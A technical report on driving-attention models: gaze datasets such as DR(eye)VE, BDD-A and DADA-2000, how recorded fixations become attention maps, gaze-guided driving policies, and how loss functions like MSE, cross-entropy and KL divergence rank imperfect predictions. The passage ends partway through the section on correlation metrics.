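# Training driving-attention models to match human drivers, and how standard loss functions can mislead them

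## What a driving-attention model is trained to do

A driving-attention model is a machine-learning model trained on recordings of where people look while driving. Some of these models predict where a driver would look in a given road scene. Others drive a car, and their training uses human gaze to influence which parts of the camera image affect how they drive.

A driver is following a car down a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb between two parked vans and a digital billboard above the pavement changes its picture. An attentive driver watches the road ahead, glances at the pedestrian and brakes. The driver may also glance at the billboard, which is irrelevant to the driving. Given this view through the windscreen, a gaze predictor should produce a map with high values where drivers' eyes would go, while a driving model should slow the car down.

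### Predicting where a driver would look

Human vision is sharp only in the fovea, the central two degrees or so of the visual field, so the eyes have to move to examine anything closely. They move in jumps called saccades, which last a few tens of milliseconds (Biswas, 2024, *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving*), and people do not process what their gaze crosses during a jump. Between saccades, the eyes rest on one place for anywhere from a fraction of a second to several seconds, which is called a fixation.

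Researchers turn recorded fixations into a human attention map, a grid the size of the image. Its values sum to one and are high where drivers looked and near zero elsewhere. In the map for the street scene, 50% of the total might fall on the road and the car ahead, 40% on the pedestrian and 10% on the billboard.

In the prediction task defined in *Investigating and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers’ Gaze* (Kotseruba, 2024), a model takes a short run of colour images from the driver's viewpoint, optionally with a description of what the driver is doing and of the surroundings. It then produces a predicted attention map for the last image, with higher values where the driver is more likely to look. An early network, from *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* (Palazzi, Solera and colleagues, 2016), took 16 consecutive frames, on the assumption that half a second of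 video holds enough information. A recent one, from *FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026), takes a driving image and a text prompt that describes the scene.

Training needs a number that says how wrong a prediction is. The loss function supplies it, usually as an average over all training frames:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input for frame $i$, $y_i$ is the human attention map for that frame, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch on a single frame. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise $L$. For $\ell$, Palazzi and colleagues used the mean squared difference between the predicted and human maps. Liu and colleagues combined binary cross-entropy, which scores each cell separately, with KL divergence, which heavily penalises a near-zero prediction where people looked.

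The averaging matters as much as the choice of $\ell$, because it gives every frame equal weight. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 frames show a pedestrian stepping out. Model A has an error of 0.5 on ordinary frames and 5 on pedestrian frames, so its average loss is 0.59. Model B has errors of 0.7 and 1, so its average loss is 0.706. Minimizing the average loss therefore selects model A, although model B's error is one-fifth as large on the frames a safety engineer would care about.

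The main proposed use is driver warning. A system predicts where an attentive driver would look, compares that with where the actual driver is looking, and gives a warning if the two differ in a way that matters. Kotseruba points out that a bad prediction can lead to poor guidance and so to an accident, or to needless warnings that discourage people from using the system. Palazzi and colleagues instead had in mind an assistant that suggests where to look and never intervenes.

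Driver monitoring, which checks whether a person is distracted or drowsy, also needs a model that estimates where the driver is currently looking from a camera pointed at their face. A gaze predictor uses only images of the road to estimate where a driver would probably look. A warning system of the kind Kotseruba describes needs both models.

### What draws a driver's eyes

Saliency originally meant how strongly a part of a scene stands out and attracts the eye. This kind of attention is called bottom-up because it comes from the image itself, as when a bright, moving billboard draws a driver's gaze. Task-driven (top-down) attention comes from what the person is trying to do. A pedestrian may be a small figure in a dark coat, but the driver still needs to look at them to avoid hitting them.

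Both influence drivers' attention, and how they combine is an open research problem, according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*. The experiments they review give the task a large role. Drivers told to prioritize keeping their speed over following another vehicle check the speedometer more often. When part of a traffic scene changes between two views, people miss changes to trees and buildings more often than changes to vehicles and signs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also mention a proposed further source of control, past experience and reward, which would account for a driver's habits on a familiar route.

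Researchers somewhat misleadingly call almost any predicted attention map a "saliency map", even where the predicted attention has nothing to do with bright colours or motion. Kotseruba found in a survey that most gaze predictors learn a correlation between road images and gaze without explicitly modelling the driver's task.

Drivers also don't always look where they should. Palazzi and colleagues assumed that their drivers drove thoughtfully and that distractions follow no fixed pattern, so a model can treat them as outliers. This is plausible for a stray glance at a cloud, but much less so for a billboard, which is designed to catch everybody's eye. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, raises the problem for safety-critical cases and gives the example of a driver who fixates on the vehicle that caused a first accident and overlooks the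 motorcycles and pedestrians that could be part of a second.

### Driving with attention shaped by gaze

A driving policy is a model that turns observations into driving. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard notation, in which the policy receives an observation $o_t$ at each time step $t$, such as a camera image plus the car's speed, and outputs an action $a_t$ (steering, throttle and brake). Many newer policies output a planned path instead. Liu and colleagues trained one that takes sensor data, a navigation command and the car's state, and outputs eight future positions with headings, spaced half a second apart.

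The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recordings of an expert driver. The loss has the same averaged form as before, except that $y_i$ is now the expert's action. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a policy on about 14 hours of human driving, and added the driver's intention (for example, turn left at the next intersection) to each observation to specify which turn to take. The method is attractive because its training data is cheap to collect. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) notes that fleets of human-driven cars can provide this data without extensive labelling.

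Human gaze can guide a policy's internal attention during training. Many driving networks compute a weight for each region of the image and multiply that region's features by it, so that regions with high weights have more influence on later computation. These weights can be drawn over the image as a heat map. In networks without such weights, activation strengths serve the same purpose. Plain behaviour cloning adjusts the weights only to help reproduce the expert's actions. Training with gaze adds another objective, such as a penalty when the internal attention departs from the human attention map. Biswas instead trains the policy so that its actions respond to changes in the regions the driver looked at. That design needs gaze only during training, so the finished policy runs without an eye tracker.

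Biswas asks why an automated car should learn from human attention if the aim is to exceed human drivers, and proposes treating gaze as an informed prior, a sensible starting guess about which parts of a very large image matter. On this view, gaze helps the driving policy narrow down the possible explanations for why the driver braked, without requiring it to copy human limits.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

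An open-loop test compares a model's output with recorded human data, without the model controlling anything. Researchers normally test gaze predictors this way, by comparing predicted maps with recorded ones. They can also test driving policies this way, for example by measuring the average distance between the planned path and the path the human drove.

In a closed-loop test the policy controls the car, usually in simulation. Suppose a policy brakes half a second late for the pedestrian. In an open-loop test, the next frame still shows the street from where the human driver stopped, so the late braking counts only as a small error. In a closed-loop test, the next frame shows the pedestrian closer. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that open-loop tests therefore cannot measure how errors build up, how the policy interacts with other road users, or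 whether it can recover. It concludes that open-loop scores are auxiliary indicators and should not count as final evidence of driving quality. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) had already warned that good open-loop results do not necessarily lead to good driving.

Open-loop tests are still used because they need few resources and no simulator. In one hybrid test, *DriveE2E* (2025), the policy drives through simulated images while the other road users replay recorded real movements, so the traffic is realistic but none of them react to the policy's car.

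Most closed-loop work in this field uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving that Dosovitskiy and colleagues released in 2017. One program simulates the world and renders the scene. The driving policy runs in another program, which receives sensor readings and sends back steering, acceleration and braking commands. The simulator also records collisions and how far the car strays onto the pavement or into the wrong lane. Its pedestrians mostly keep to pavements and crossings but can cross the road at any point, so the scene with the parked vans can be staged easily and safely. The first version had two towns, one for training and one for testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used six towns.

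CARLA is useful for gaze research because Biswas and collaborators built DReyeVR, a virtual-reality version in which a person drives through the simulated streets while the headset tracks their eyes. Researchers can record gaze in the same environment where they later test the policy.

### Gaze, awareness and reliance

In this literature, "attention" can mean gaze (where the eyes point), awareness (what the driver takes in) or reliance (what the driver's decision depends on). An eye tracker measures gaze. Much of the confusion about gaze-trained models comes from failing to distinguish these three meanings.

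People can look at something and fail to notice it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe "looked but failed to see" accidents, in which a driver at a T-junction pulls out in front of an approaching motorcycle, bicycle or car. People also notice things in their peripheral vision, which makes up more than 95% of the visual field. Experienced drivers can steer by peripheral vision alone, although they then respond slowly when a car ahead brakes suddenly. Gaze is therefore imperfect evidence of awareness, and *MAAD* (2021) treats it that way. Its model combines gaze with visual saliency to estimate what it calls attended awareness, and its dataset includes third-person judgements of that awareness alongside accurate gaze recordings.

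A decision relies on an element of the scene if changing that element, with everything else held fixed, would change the decision. Suppose the driver is looking at the billboard while braking for the pedestrian, whom the driver has noticed at the edge of vision. The driver is aware of both, but the braking relies on the pedestrian and would happen without the billboard. A model trained on the gaze in that frame still learns to mark the billboard as important.

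A driving policy's internal attention can also differ from what the policy relies on. A high attention weight means that a region had a large influence at one stage of the network, but later stages may discard that region's information. Some inputs, such as the car's speed, are not part of the image, so they never appear on a heat map, however much the policy depends on them. Kotseruba reports cases in which pixel-level attention maps do not adequately reflect the system's decisions. Unlike with a human driver, researchers can run a policy through the same moment again. Biswas blurs one region of the image at a time and measures how much the policy's output changes. If blurring the pedestrian doesn't change the output, the policy was not relying on a clear view of the pedestrian, even if its attention weights there were high.

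Using gaze to correct which parts of the image a policy relies on therefore requires assuming that drivers mostly look at what their decisions depend on. Biswas states this assumption openly and calls gaze a noisy approximation of the causal part of the image. Liu and colleagues avoided it in the planning half of their work by having an annotator choose the object that mattered to the driving decision and mark its location in the image by hand.

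### Two ways to get a low loss for the wrong reason

Drivers look at the road straight ahead most of the time (the centre bias), so a gaze predictor can reach a low average loss by producing nearly the same map for every frame, with one bright patch there. A model that does this barely changes its map when a pedestrian steps into the road.

A driving policy can reach a low average loss by relying on a cue that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it, such as the car's own recent speed. Researchers call this causal confusion. The policy matches the recorded driving as long as the cue predicts the expert's action, but it may fail to brake when a pedestrian is the only reason to do so.

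## Recording drivers' gaze and building training targets

A gaze predictor can score well by always predicting that the driver looks straight ahead, but only because the drivers in its training data mostly looked there. The strength of this bias depends on whom the researchers recorded, in which scenes, and how they turned eye positions into human attention maps. Researchers can record people driving on the road, watching a video in a laboratory, or using a driving simulator.

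### On the road

Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, put eye-tracking glasses on eight drivers to make DR(eye)VE, a standard dataset in the field. The drivers, seven men and one woman, all aged 20 to 40, drove in city centres, in the countryside and on motorways over more than two months, day and night, in sun, cloud and rain. The glasses tracked their pupils 60 times a second and filmed the scene from the driver's viewpoint, while a camera on the roof filmed the road.

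In *Look Both Ways*, Kasahara, Stent and Park used similar glasses to record 28 drivers on public roads, while an instructor in the passenger seat gave directions. They also filmed the driver's face, to train models that estimate gaze from the face alone. Two more cameras filmed the road from slightly different positions, which let them calculate the distance to whatever the driver was looking at.

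The people in these datasets had to steer, brake and watch their speed, and their gaze changed with driving conditions. Palazzi and colleagues averaged the attention maps within each speed range and found that drivers look at many things when the car is nearly stationary. As speed increases, their gaze narrows towards the vanishing point, where the edges of the road seem to meet. Palazzi and colleagues connect this to earlier work in which drivers' useful field of view narrowed at speed. However, they didn't control for the type of road. People drive fastest on motorways, where there is less to look at, so some of the effect may come from the road. Weather seems to matter too. The average training map predicted gaze better in rain (a KL divergence of 1.53, where lower is better) than in sun (1.75), which suggests that drivers keep their eyes ahead when it rains.

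Road recording captures only one driver per scene, because nobody else can be in the same spot at the same moment. There is therefore no way to tell whether most drivers would also have glanced to the left or whether the glance was that driver's habit. Road recording also captures very few emergencies. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, counted 464 braking events in the six hours of DR(eye)VE and an average of one pedestrian in every 25 frames. They wrote that models trained on DR(eye)VE tend to become vanishing-point detectors.

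### In the laboratory

Xia and colleagues therefore built their own dataset, BDD-A, from a large public collection of dashboard videos. They picked clips in which the car braked in a busy area, and cut each one to run from 6.5 seconds before the braking to 3.5 seconds after it. People with more than a year of driving experience watched the clips while imagining they were driving instructors in the passenger seat, and pressed the space bar whenever the student driver needed a correction or a warning. An eye tracker on the desk recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second.

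In *DADA*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2019) built DADA-2000, a dataset of accident videos from public datasets and video websites. They left the videos untrimmed, so almost half of the frames come before the accident begins. Twenty people with at least three years of driving experience watched the videos in a dimmed room and imagined that they were driving. Each session contained 40 clips, of the same type of accident where possible, to keep the viewers' attention from becoming chaotic. This grouping probably biased where they looked, since someone who has just watched twenty clips of cars hitting motorbikes will be looking for a motorbike in the next one.

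For *MAAD*, 23 people watched DR(eye)VE's road videos with their chins on a rest, supervising the car as a safety driver would supervise an automated one. About 40 minutes of the video had 16 or more viewers, enough to see how much people's gaze differs in the same scene. In 30% of the gaze recordings, the researchers blurred the video, turned it upside down, told viewers to look only at the structure of the road, or put snippets of text on the screen for them to read.

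The viewers in these experiments don't control the car. They don't crash if they look in the wrong place, they have no mirrors or speedometer to check, and they often don't know where the car is about to turn. Pal, Mondal and Christensen argue in *Looking at the right stuff* that people who imagine themselves in the passenger seat cannot realistically reproduce a driver's gaze.

Xia and colleagues compared the two methods by showing 200 ten-second clips from DR(eye)VE to laboratory viewers. The maps recorded in the car covered significantly fewer of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the scene than the laboratory maps did. Some of that difference is expected, because a map pooled from several people usually covers more objects than a map from one. They also asked 32 people online which of the two maps was closer to where a good driver would look, and in 71% of 736 trials people chose the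 laboratory map. Because the question was about a good driver, the answers are evidence of where people think drivers should look, which may not be where drivers do look. Xia and colleagues don't claim that laboratory maps are better in general.

### In a simulator

In a driving simulator, a person controls the car, and researchers can stage the same danger for each driver. DReyeVR, the virtual-reality version of CARLA, is built for such experiments. But the drivers' views diverge as soon as one of them brakes earlier than another, so researchers can't pool gaze frame by frame as they can with a video. Palazzi and colleagues also object that controlled experiments put less mental load on people than real conditions do, which changes what they attend to.

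Some papers, including *From Scene to Object* (Ke, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), list BDD-A and DADA-2000 as simulator datasets, but the viewers in both datasets only watched recordings.

| Dataset | Setting | People | Size | Gaze recordings per scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR(eye)VE, Palazzi and colleagues | Road | 8 drivers | 555,000 frames, about 6 hours | 1 |
| Look Both Ways, Kasahara and colleagues | Road | 28 drivers | 123,297 frames, 6.8 hours | 1 |
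| BDD-A, Xia and colleagues | Laboratory | 45 viewers | 1,232 clips, 3.5 hours | At least 4 |
| DADA-2000, Fang and colleagues | Laboratory | 20 viewers | 2,000 clips, 658,476 frames, 6.1 hours | At least 5 |
| *MAAD* | Laboratory | 23 viewers | 24.5 hours of gaze on 6.2 hours of video | Varies; 16 or more for about 40 minutes |

### From eye positions to an attention map

An eye tracker records a stream of gaze positions. Converting these into a human attention map takes several steps, and the choice made at each step changes what the model learns.

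The first step is to project the gaze onto the road video. Eye-tracking glasses report gaze as a pixel in their own video, which moves with the driver's head, while the model will see the video from the fixed camera. Palazzi and colleagues find matching details in the two images and use them to compute a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix $H$ that carries a point $\tilde{x}_g$ in the glasses' image to a point $\tilde{x}_s$ in the road image:

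$$\tilde{x}_s \propto H\,\tilde{x}_g$$

The tildes mean that each point has a third coordinate, which the method divides out at the end. The matrix is exact if the scene is flat or if both cameras are in the same place. Neither is true on a street, and the error is largest for nearby objects. If the cameras are 0.7 metres apart and the matrix lines up the distant background, a pedestrian 10 metres away ends up about 4 degrees from where they should be.

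Palazzi and colleagues say that in practice the method always put objects in the right position. The *MAAD* researchers disagree, and they collected gaze data in the laboratory partly because they thought DR(eye)VE's projection had accumulated significant measurement errors. Kasahara and colleagues first tried to work out the position of the glasses by tracking printed markers, but found the result too sensitive to small errors in the estimated rotation and went back to a homography. Laboratory studies avoid the problem because viewers look at the road video itself, so a screen position converts directly into an image position.

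Next, the tracker's software separates fixations from saccades, usually by eye speed, and researchers discard the saccades. A higher sampling rate makes this easier. BDD-A's tracker records 30 samples during a 30-millisecond saccade, while DR(eye)VE's glasses record about two.

What remains is at most one point per person per moment, which is a poor description of what a driver is attending to, so researchers pool. With one driver, they can only pool over time. Palazzi and colleagues take the 25 frames (one second) centred on frame $t$ and compute

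$$F_t(x)=\max_{i}\ \mathcal{N}\big(x \mid H_{t+i}^{t}\,p_{t+i},\ \Sigma\big)$$

Here $p_{t+i}$ is the gaze point in a neighbouring frame, $H_{t+i}^{t}$ moves it to the corresponding place in frame $t$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian, a round bump centred on that place with a width set by $\Sigma$. The map's value at each pixel $x$ is the highest of the 25 bumps' values there.

Taking the highest value instead of the average gives brief glances more weight. If the driver looks at the road for 20 of the 25 frames and at the pedestrian for 5, averaging gives the road 80% of the map and the pedestrian 20%. Taking the highest value gives them 50% each, because a short glance produces as high a peak as a long one. Palazzi and colleagues chose this method because an earlier version of their dataset smoothed gaze over time and lost brief glances, for example at traffic lights. They also cite psychological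 studies in which the order of people's fixations within a second was highly subjective. The drawback is that the map no longer shows how long the driver looked at anything.

Pooling over time also smears moving objects. The matrix between frames corrects for camera motion, but a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second moves 0.75 metres in half a second, more than the width of their body. Fang and colleagues rejected pooling over time because it makes the crash object harder to locate. They keep each fixation in its own frame and draw longer fixations as larger spots.

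In the laboratory, researchers can combine gaze data from several people. Xia and colleagues combine the gaze of everyone who watched a clip, because they reason that different viewers notice different important objects and that their stray glances average out. With four viewers, stray glances average out only roughly, since one person's glance at a billboard can still account for a quarter of the map. Fang and colleagues keep all the viewers' fixations in the frame without averaging them, because they regard the differences as subjective.

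Then comes the blur, which Palazzi and colleagues apply in the same formula as the pooling. A fixation is a point, but the tracker isn't accurate to the pixel and the fovea covers an area, so researchers replace each point with a Gaussian bump. How wide it should be depends on the camera. Take an image that is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees:

$$\frac{1280\ \text{pixels}}{60^\circ}\approx 21\ \text{pixels per degree}$$

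The two degrees of a driver's sharp vision cover about 43 pixels on average. An ordinary lens gives about 19 pixels per degree in the centre of the image and 26 at the edges. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres away covers about one degree, or 20 pixels.

Palazzi and colleagues based the width of their blur on the measured error of the glasses. They had 20 people look at calibration patterns 5 to 15 metres away, averaged the errors, and arrived at a variance of 200, a standard deviation of about 14 pixels. In the example image, a bump of that width centred on the pedestrian would have about half its weight within the pedestrian's width. With a standard deviation of two degrees, less than a fifth would be on the pedestrian, and a model could match the map quite well by marking the general area. With a very narrow bump, a tracker error of half a degree (11 pixels) would count as a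 real difference in where the driver looked.

A blur in pixels doesn't transfer between cameras, because the same 14 pixels cover a different angle with a different lens or resolution. Kasahara and colleagues define the blur by angle instead:

$$s_g(x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\kappa\, g\cdot s(x)\big)}{\sum_{x'}\exp\!\big(\kappa\, g\cdot s(x')\big)}$$

Here $g$ is the direction of gaze and $s(x)$ is the direction from the eye to the object shown at pixel $x$, both unit vectors. Their dot product is largest when the directions coincide, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the bump narrower. Computing $s(x)$ requires the distance to each object, which is why there are two road cameras.

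A finer blur would also make little difference because the model's output is coarse. The network that Xia and colleagues trained produces a grid of 64 × 36 cells. On the 1,280-pixel-wide image, each cell would be 20 pixels wide, the same width as the pedestrian.

Finally, researchers normalise the map by dividing every value by the total, so that the values sum to one. The map can then serve as a probability distribution, which KL divergence requires. Normalising also means that anything a driver looks at reduces the weight on everything else. A pedestrian who has all the weight on an empty street may have a third of it at a busy junction, although the driver has just as much reason to look at them.

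### When the map is wrong

DR(eye)VE has the most detailed record of its own errors. Palazzi and colleagues picked out the stretches of video in which the attention map had a correlation below 0.3 with the average map for that drive, which came to 108,060 frames, or about 20% of the dataset. Annotators then sorted them into four groups:

- errors, where the tracker or the projection failed, for example in extreme light;
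- inattentive, where the driver looked at something unrelated to driving, such as an advertisement;
- subjective, where the glance depended on the individual, such as a road sign that only a newcomer needs to read;
- acting, which is everything else, and in which drivers were mostly looking away from the centre in order to do something such as turning or overtaking.

The first two groups are obvious label noise, and a researcher can remove them. But the annotators only inspected frames in which the driver looked away from the usual place. A distracted driver who stares at the road ahead produces an ordinary map, and so does a tracker error that lands in the centre. Errors of both kinds therefore stay in the training data.

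Gaze recordings also miss what drivers see with their peripheral vision. Palazzi and colleagues noticed that their drivers often didn't look at road signs, oncoming cars or pedestrians on the pavement. They attribute this to peripheral vision and add that many of these objects first appear near the vanishing point, so a driver watching that point has already seen them from a distance. If they are right, a near-zero value on a pedestrian in the gaze map often means that the driver had already noticed the pedestrian, but a model trained on the map learns to treat such pedestrians as unimportant.

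Drivers who look at something but fail to notice it, as in the T-junction accidents that Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe, are harder to detect. Fang and colleagues measured how quickly people noticed the object that was about to crash, across 26 types of accident. They timed this from when half of the object had come into view to when the peak of the attention map first fell on it. For most types, viewers were late by at most 13 frames on average, or a little under half a second. This is encouraging for accident warning, but the method only measures the time until people looked. It would count a viewer who looked at the object without registering it as having noticed it, and would miss a viewer who saw it at the edge of vision.

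In *MAAD*, annotators tried to label awareness itself. They watched clips of about ten seconds with the viewer's gaze drawn on the video as two circles, one the size of the fovea's field and one four times as wide. At the end of each clip, a cross marked a place in the image, and the annotators rated from 1 to 5 whether the viewer had attended to that place and was aware of it. They labelled 53,983 clips.

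These labels improve on raw gaze by allowing for memory. If a viewer looked at a cyclist two seconds ago, an annotator can judge that the viewer still knows about the cyclist. But the annotators can see only where the viewer looked. When someone looks straight at a motorcycle and doesn't notice it, the annotator will probably give a high rating, so the labels are likely to be wrong in the cases that cause these accidents. The researchers call the labels imperfect and say they could not probe a viewer's working memory directly.

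BDD-A's viewers pressed a key when they saw danger, which gives some evidence of noticing that is independent of their gaze. The attention maps use only the viewers' eye positions.

### Adding the objects that drivers should watch

If drivers' gaze misses things that matter, one response is to change the target. In 2020 Pal and colleagues proposed a target called SAGE, for "semantics augmented gaze". They run Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects and traces their outlines, on every frame. They keep the classes they consider relevant to driving, including people, bicycles, cars, buses, traffic lights and stop signs, but also fire hydrants, parking meters and benches. They then combine the detected objects, all with equal weight, into a single mask and lay it over the gaze map.

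The training targets keep the drivers' gaze because a mask alone gives every object equal importance and is blank on an empty country road, where a driver still watches the road edges and lane markings.

Pal and colleagues trained four existing networks on BDD-A, once with the ordinary gaze maps and once with SAGE, and report that SAGE did better in 49 of 56 comparisons. On the full test set, KL divergence fell for three of the networks (for example, from 1.28 to 0.73) and rose for the fourth, from 1.10 to 1.35. The F1 score (0 to 1), which measures how well the predicted map covers the detected objects without extending beyond them, rose from 0.10–0.15 to 0.37–0.64.

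Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. For KL divergence on the full test set, Pal and colleagues scored each network against the kind of map it had trained on, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The SAGE maps may be easier targets, since large solid shapes are easier to predict than small moving bumps. For F1, they scored both networks against Mask R-CNN's outlines, which only one of the networks had seen in training.

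The test on people crossing at junctions is more informative. It uses clips from a different dataset, each with more than five pedestrians crossing, and scores both versions of each network against the pedestrians' outlines. Training on SAGE lowered KL divergence for all four networks, in the best case from 3.36 to 1.56. It therefore makes a network mark crossing pedestrians more reliably, even in unfamiliar videos.

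The objection to SAGE is that its targets no longer record what humans did. They mark parked cars that no driver glanced at, and if the detector misses an object, they include it only if a driver looked at it. How much this matters depends on the use. A warning system that compared a driver with a SAGE map would flag the driver as inattentive on any street with parked cars. For a driving policy, a map of relevant objects might be more useful than a record of gaze, but most of that map comes from the detector, which an engineer could use without tracking anyone's eyes. A SAGE-trained network's score is also not evidence that the network attends like a human.

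### Labels for task, object and reason

According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos's review, where drivers look depends heavily on their task, but an attention map doesn't record the task. At the same junction, a driver turning left may look left while another going straight looks ahead. Without a label for the intended route, a model receives nearly identical images with contradictory targets, and can at best predict a mixture of the two. DR(eye)VE includes the car's position, speed and course, but these don't show what the driver is about to do. Laboratory viewers didn't choose the route. According to Ke and colleagues, Kotseruba's later work supplies some of the missing context by giving the model map information and the driver's navigation intent.

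Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Where, What, Why*, added labels in words to existing gaze maps, combining DR(eye)VE, Look Both Ways, BDD-A and DADA-2000 into a dataset called W3DA. They first went through each video in order, keeping a frame only if the scene, the attention map or the attended objects had changed enough since the last frame they kept. This left 69,980 frames from 3,548 videos, split fairly evenly between normal driving, critical situations and accidents. The filtering also removed many of the near-identical frames in which a driver follows the car ahead. Xia and colleagues instead address the imbalance by sampling unusual frames more often during training.

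Zhou and colleagues then drew the attention map over each frame and gave the result to Qwen-VL-Max, a language model that accepts images, along with a description of the weather, the type of scene and what the car was doing. The model counted the attended regions and generated two labels for each: what was in it ("what") and a reason for looking there ("why"). Human experts corrected the results. The "why" labels average 24 words and give reasons such as judging a pedestrian's speed to avoid a collision.

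Zhou and colleagues trained their model, LLada, on W3DA to predict the attention map and the text explanation together. It reached a KL divergence of 1.04 on the DR(eye)VE test set, against 1.35 for the best model trained on DR(eye)VE alone. On DADA-2000 the gap was small, 1.82 against 1.86. These results don't show that the explanations helped, because LLada also contains a large pretrained language model. GazeXplain, an older design that they also trained on W3DA, scored 1.48 on DR(eye)VE, worse than several models trained without text.

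Ke and colleagues criticise how W3DA's labels were made. They argue that a language model given the road image and the gaze together tends to describe whatever is prominent in the image, including objects that nobody looked at. The labels also have only one map for the whole scene, so they don't connect the words "crossing pedestrian" to a particular part of it. A model trained on them can produce text saying that the driver should watch the pedestrian while its attention map spreads over the whole street.

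The G-W3DA dataset adds an outline for each attended object. Qwen3.5-Plus, a newer model, must find the bright regions in a greyscale picture of the gaze map before it identifies what is at those positions in the road image. It merges regions that belong to the same object and writes a description and a reason for each. SAM3, a segmentation network, then uses the description to outline the object. If it finds no confident match, it keeps up to three less certain ones, and a final check compares these candidates with the recorded gaze.

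Ke and colleagues report that, in safety-critical scenes, a model trained with these outlines scored up to 17.8% higher than earlier models on similarity, which measures how much two maps overlap. In a separate test, they report, 88.22% of human evaluators judged its maps authentic. They also say that their procedure eliminates hallucinated labels. This is a strong claim, because the language model still receives both pictures at once and the procedure relies on instructions alone to make it start with the gaze.

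The outlines are easier to trust than the reasons because anyone can check whether an outlined object lies under the recorded gaze. In both datasets, a language model wrote the first draft of the reason afterward from a picture, and neither labelling procedure includes asking the driver why they looked.

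## Choosing a loss function for attention maps

Researchers measure how far a predicted map is from the human map with about half a dozen formulas, which they use both as loss functions and as metrics (scores for comparing finished models). Which of two imperfect maps scores better often depends on the formula, and a street scene with only four regions is enough to show why.

| Region | Human map | Prediction A | Prediction B |
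| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road ahead | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Billboard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Prediction A almost completely misses the pedestrian. Prediction B covers the pedestrian but is diffuse, with 30% of its weight on the billboard and the sky, compared with 10% in the human map. In the formulas below, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the values of the human map and the prediction in region $i$, and $n$ is the number of regions. On a real map, the regions are the grid cells.

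### Squared error and cross-entropy

The simplest measure is the mean squared error, which Palazzi and colleagues used for their early network:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-q_i)^2$$

A scores 0.016 and B scores 0.030, so A is better by this measure. B's largest error is the 0.30 missing from the road, which makes up three-quarters of its total once the errors are squared. The loss depends only on the absolute size of each error, so the 0.18 missing from the pedestrian in A, 90% of the pedestrian's share, adds exactly as much to A's score as the extra 0.18 on the road.

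If a real map with 64 × 36 cells sums to one, the average cell holds about 0.0004 and the squared differences are tiny, so researchers usually rescale maps for this loss to run from 0 to 1. Most cells are still close to zero, so a blank prediction can have a low error: if 2% of the cells are at 1 and the rest are at 0, its error is only 0.02. One remedy, from a network called ML-Net, is to multiply each cell's squared error by $1/(1.1-p_i)$. This multiplies the squared error by 10 for the brightest cell and by about 0.9 for an empty cell.

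Binary cross-entropy treats each cell as a separate yes-or-no question about whether someone would look there:

$$\text{BCE}=-\sum_i\big[p_i\ln q_i+(1-p_i)\ln(1-q_i)\big]$$

B has the lower cross-entropy, 1.82 against 1.92 for A, because the logarithm heavily penalizes A's near-zero value on the pedestrian. A perfect prediction would score 1.51 on this human map, so a cross-entropy loss that levels off well above zero may have reached its lowest possible value.

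### KL divergence

KL divergence treats both maps as probability distributions:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.20, so B is better. Nearly all of A's penalty comes from the pedestrian, where its prediction is a tenth of the human value. That adds $0.20\times\ln 10=0.46$, and A's surplus on the road lowers the total by 0.16. B's largest term is 0.39 for the road, where its prediction is a little over half the human value. Each term depends on the ratio between the human and predicted values, weighted by how much people looked at that region, so a tenfold shortage on a small region can outweigh a moderate shortage on a large one.

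This also explains why diffuse maps receive small penalties. The sum penalizes weight where nobody looked only indirectly, because weight on the sky is taken from somewhere else. A completely even map scores 0.52 in this example, and with four regions it could never score more than $\ln 4$, or 1.39, whatever the human map. The score for a map that misses something people looked at has no upper limit, so spreading weight widely is safer when a model's prediction is uncertain.

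The KL formula divides by zero if the prediction is exactly zero where someone looked, so programmers add a small constant. The choice of constant can dominate the score. If A had put nothing on the pedestrian, that region would contribute 2.9 with a constant of $10^{-7}$ and 7.0 with a constant of $10^{-16}$. KL scores from two papers are comparable only if zeros were handled the same way in both.

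The order of the two maps also affects which prediction scores better. With the prediction first, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ penalises weight in places where people rarely looked, and A now scores better, with 0.16 against 0.23. Both versions are called KL divergence, so this report puts the human map first unless stated otherwise, including where researchers compare a driving model's internal attention with gaze.

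### Correlation, similarity and normalised scanpath saliency

The correlation coefficient (CC) measures whether the two maps rise and fall together:

$$\text{CC}=\frac{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(q_i-\bar q)^2}}$$

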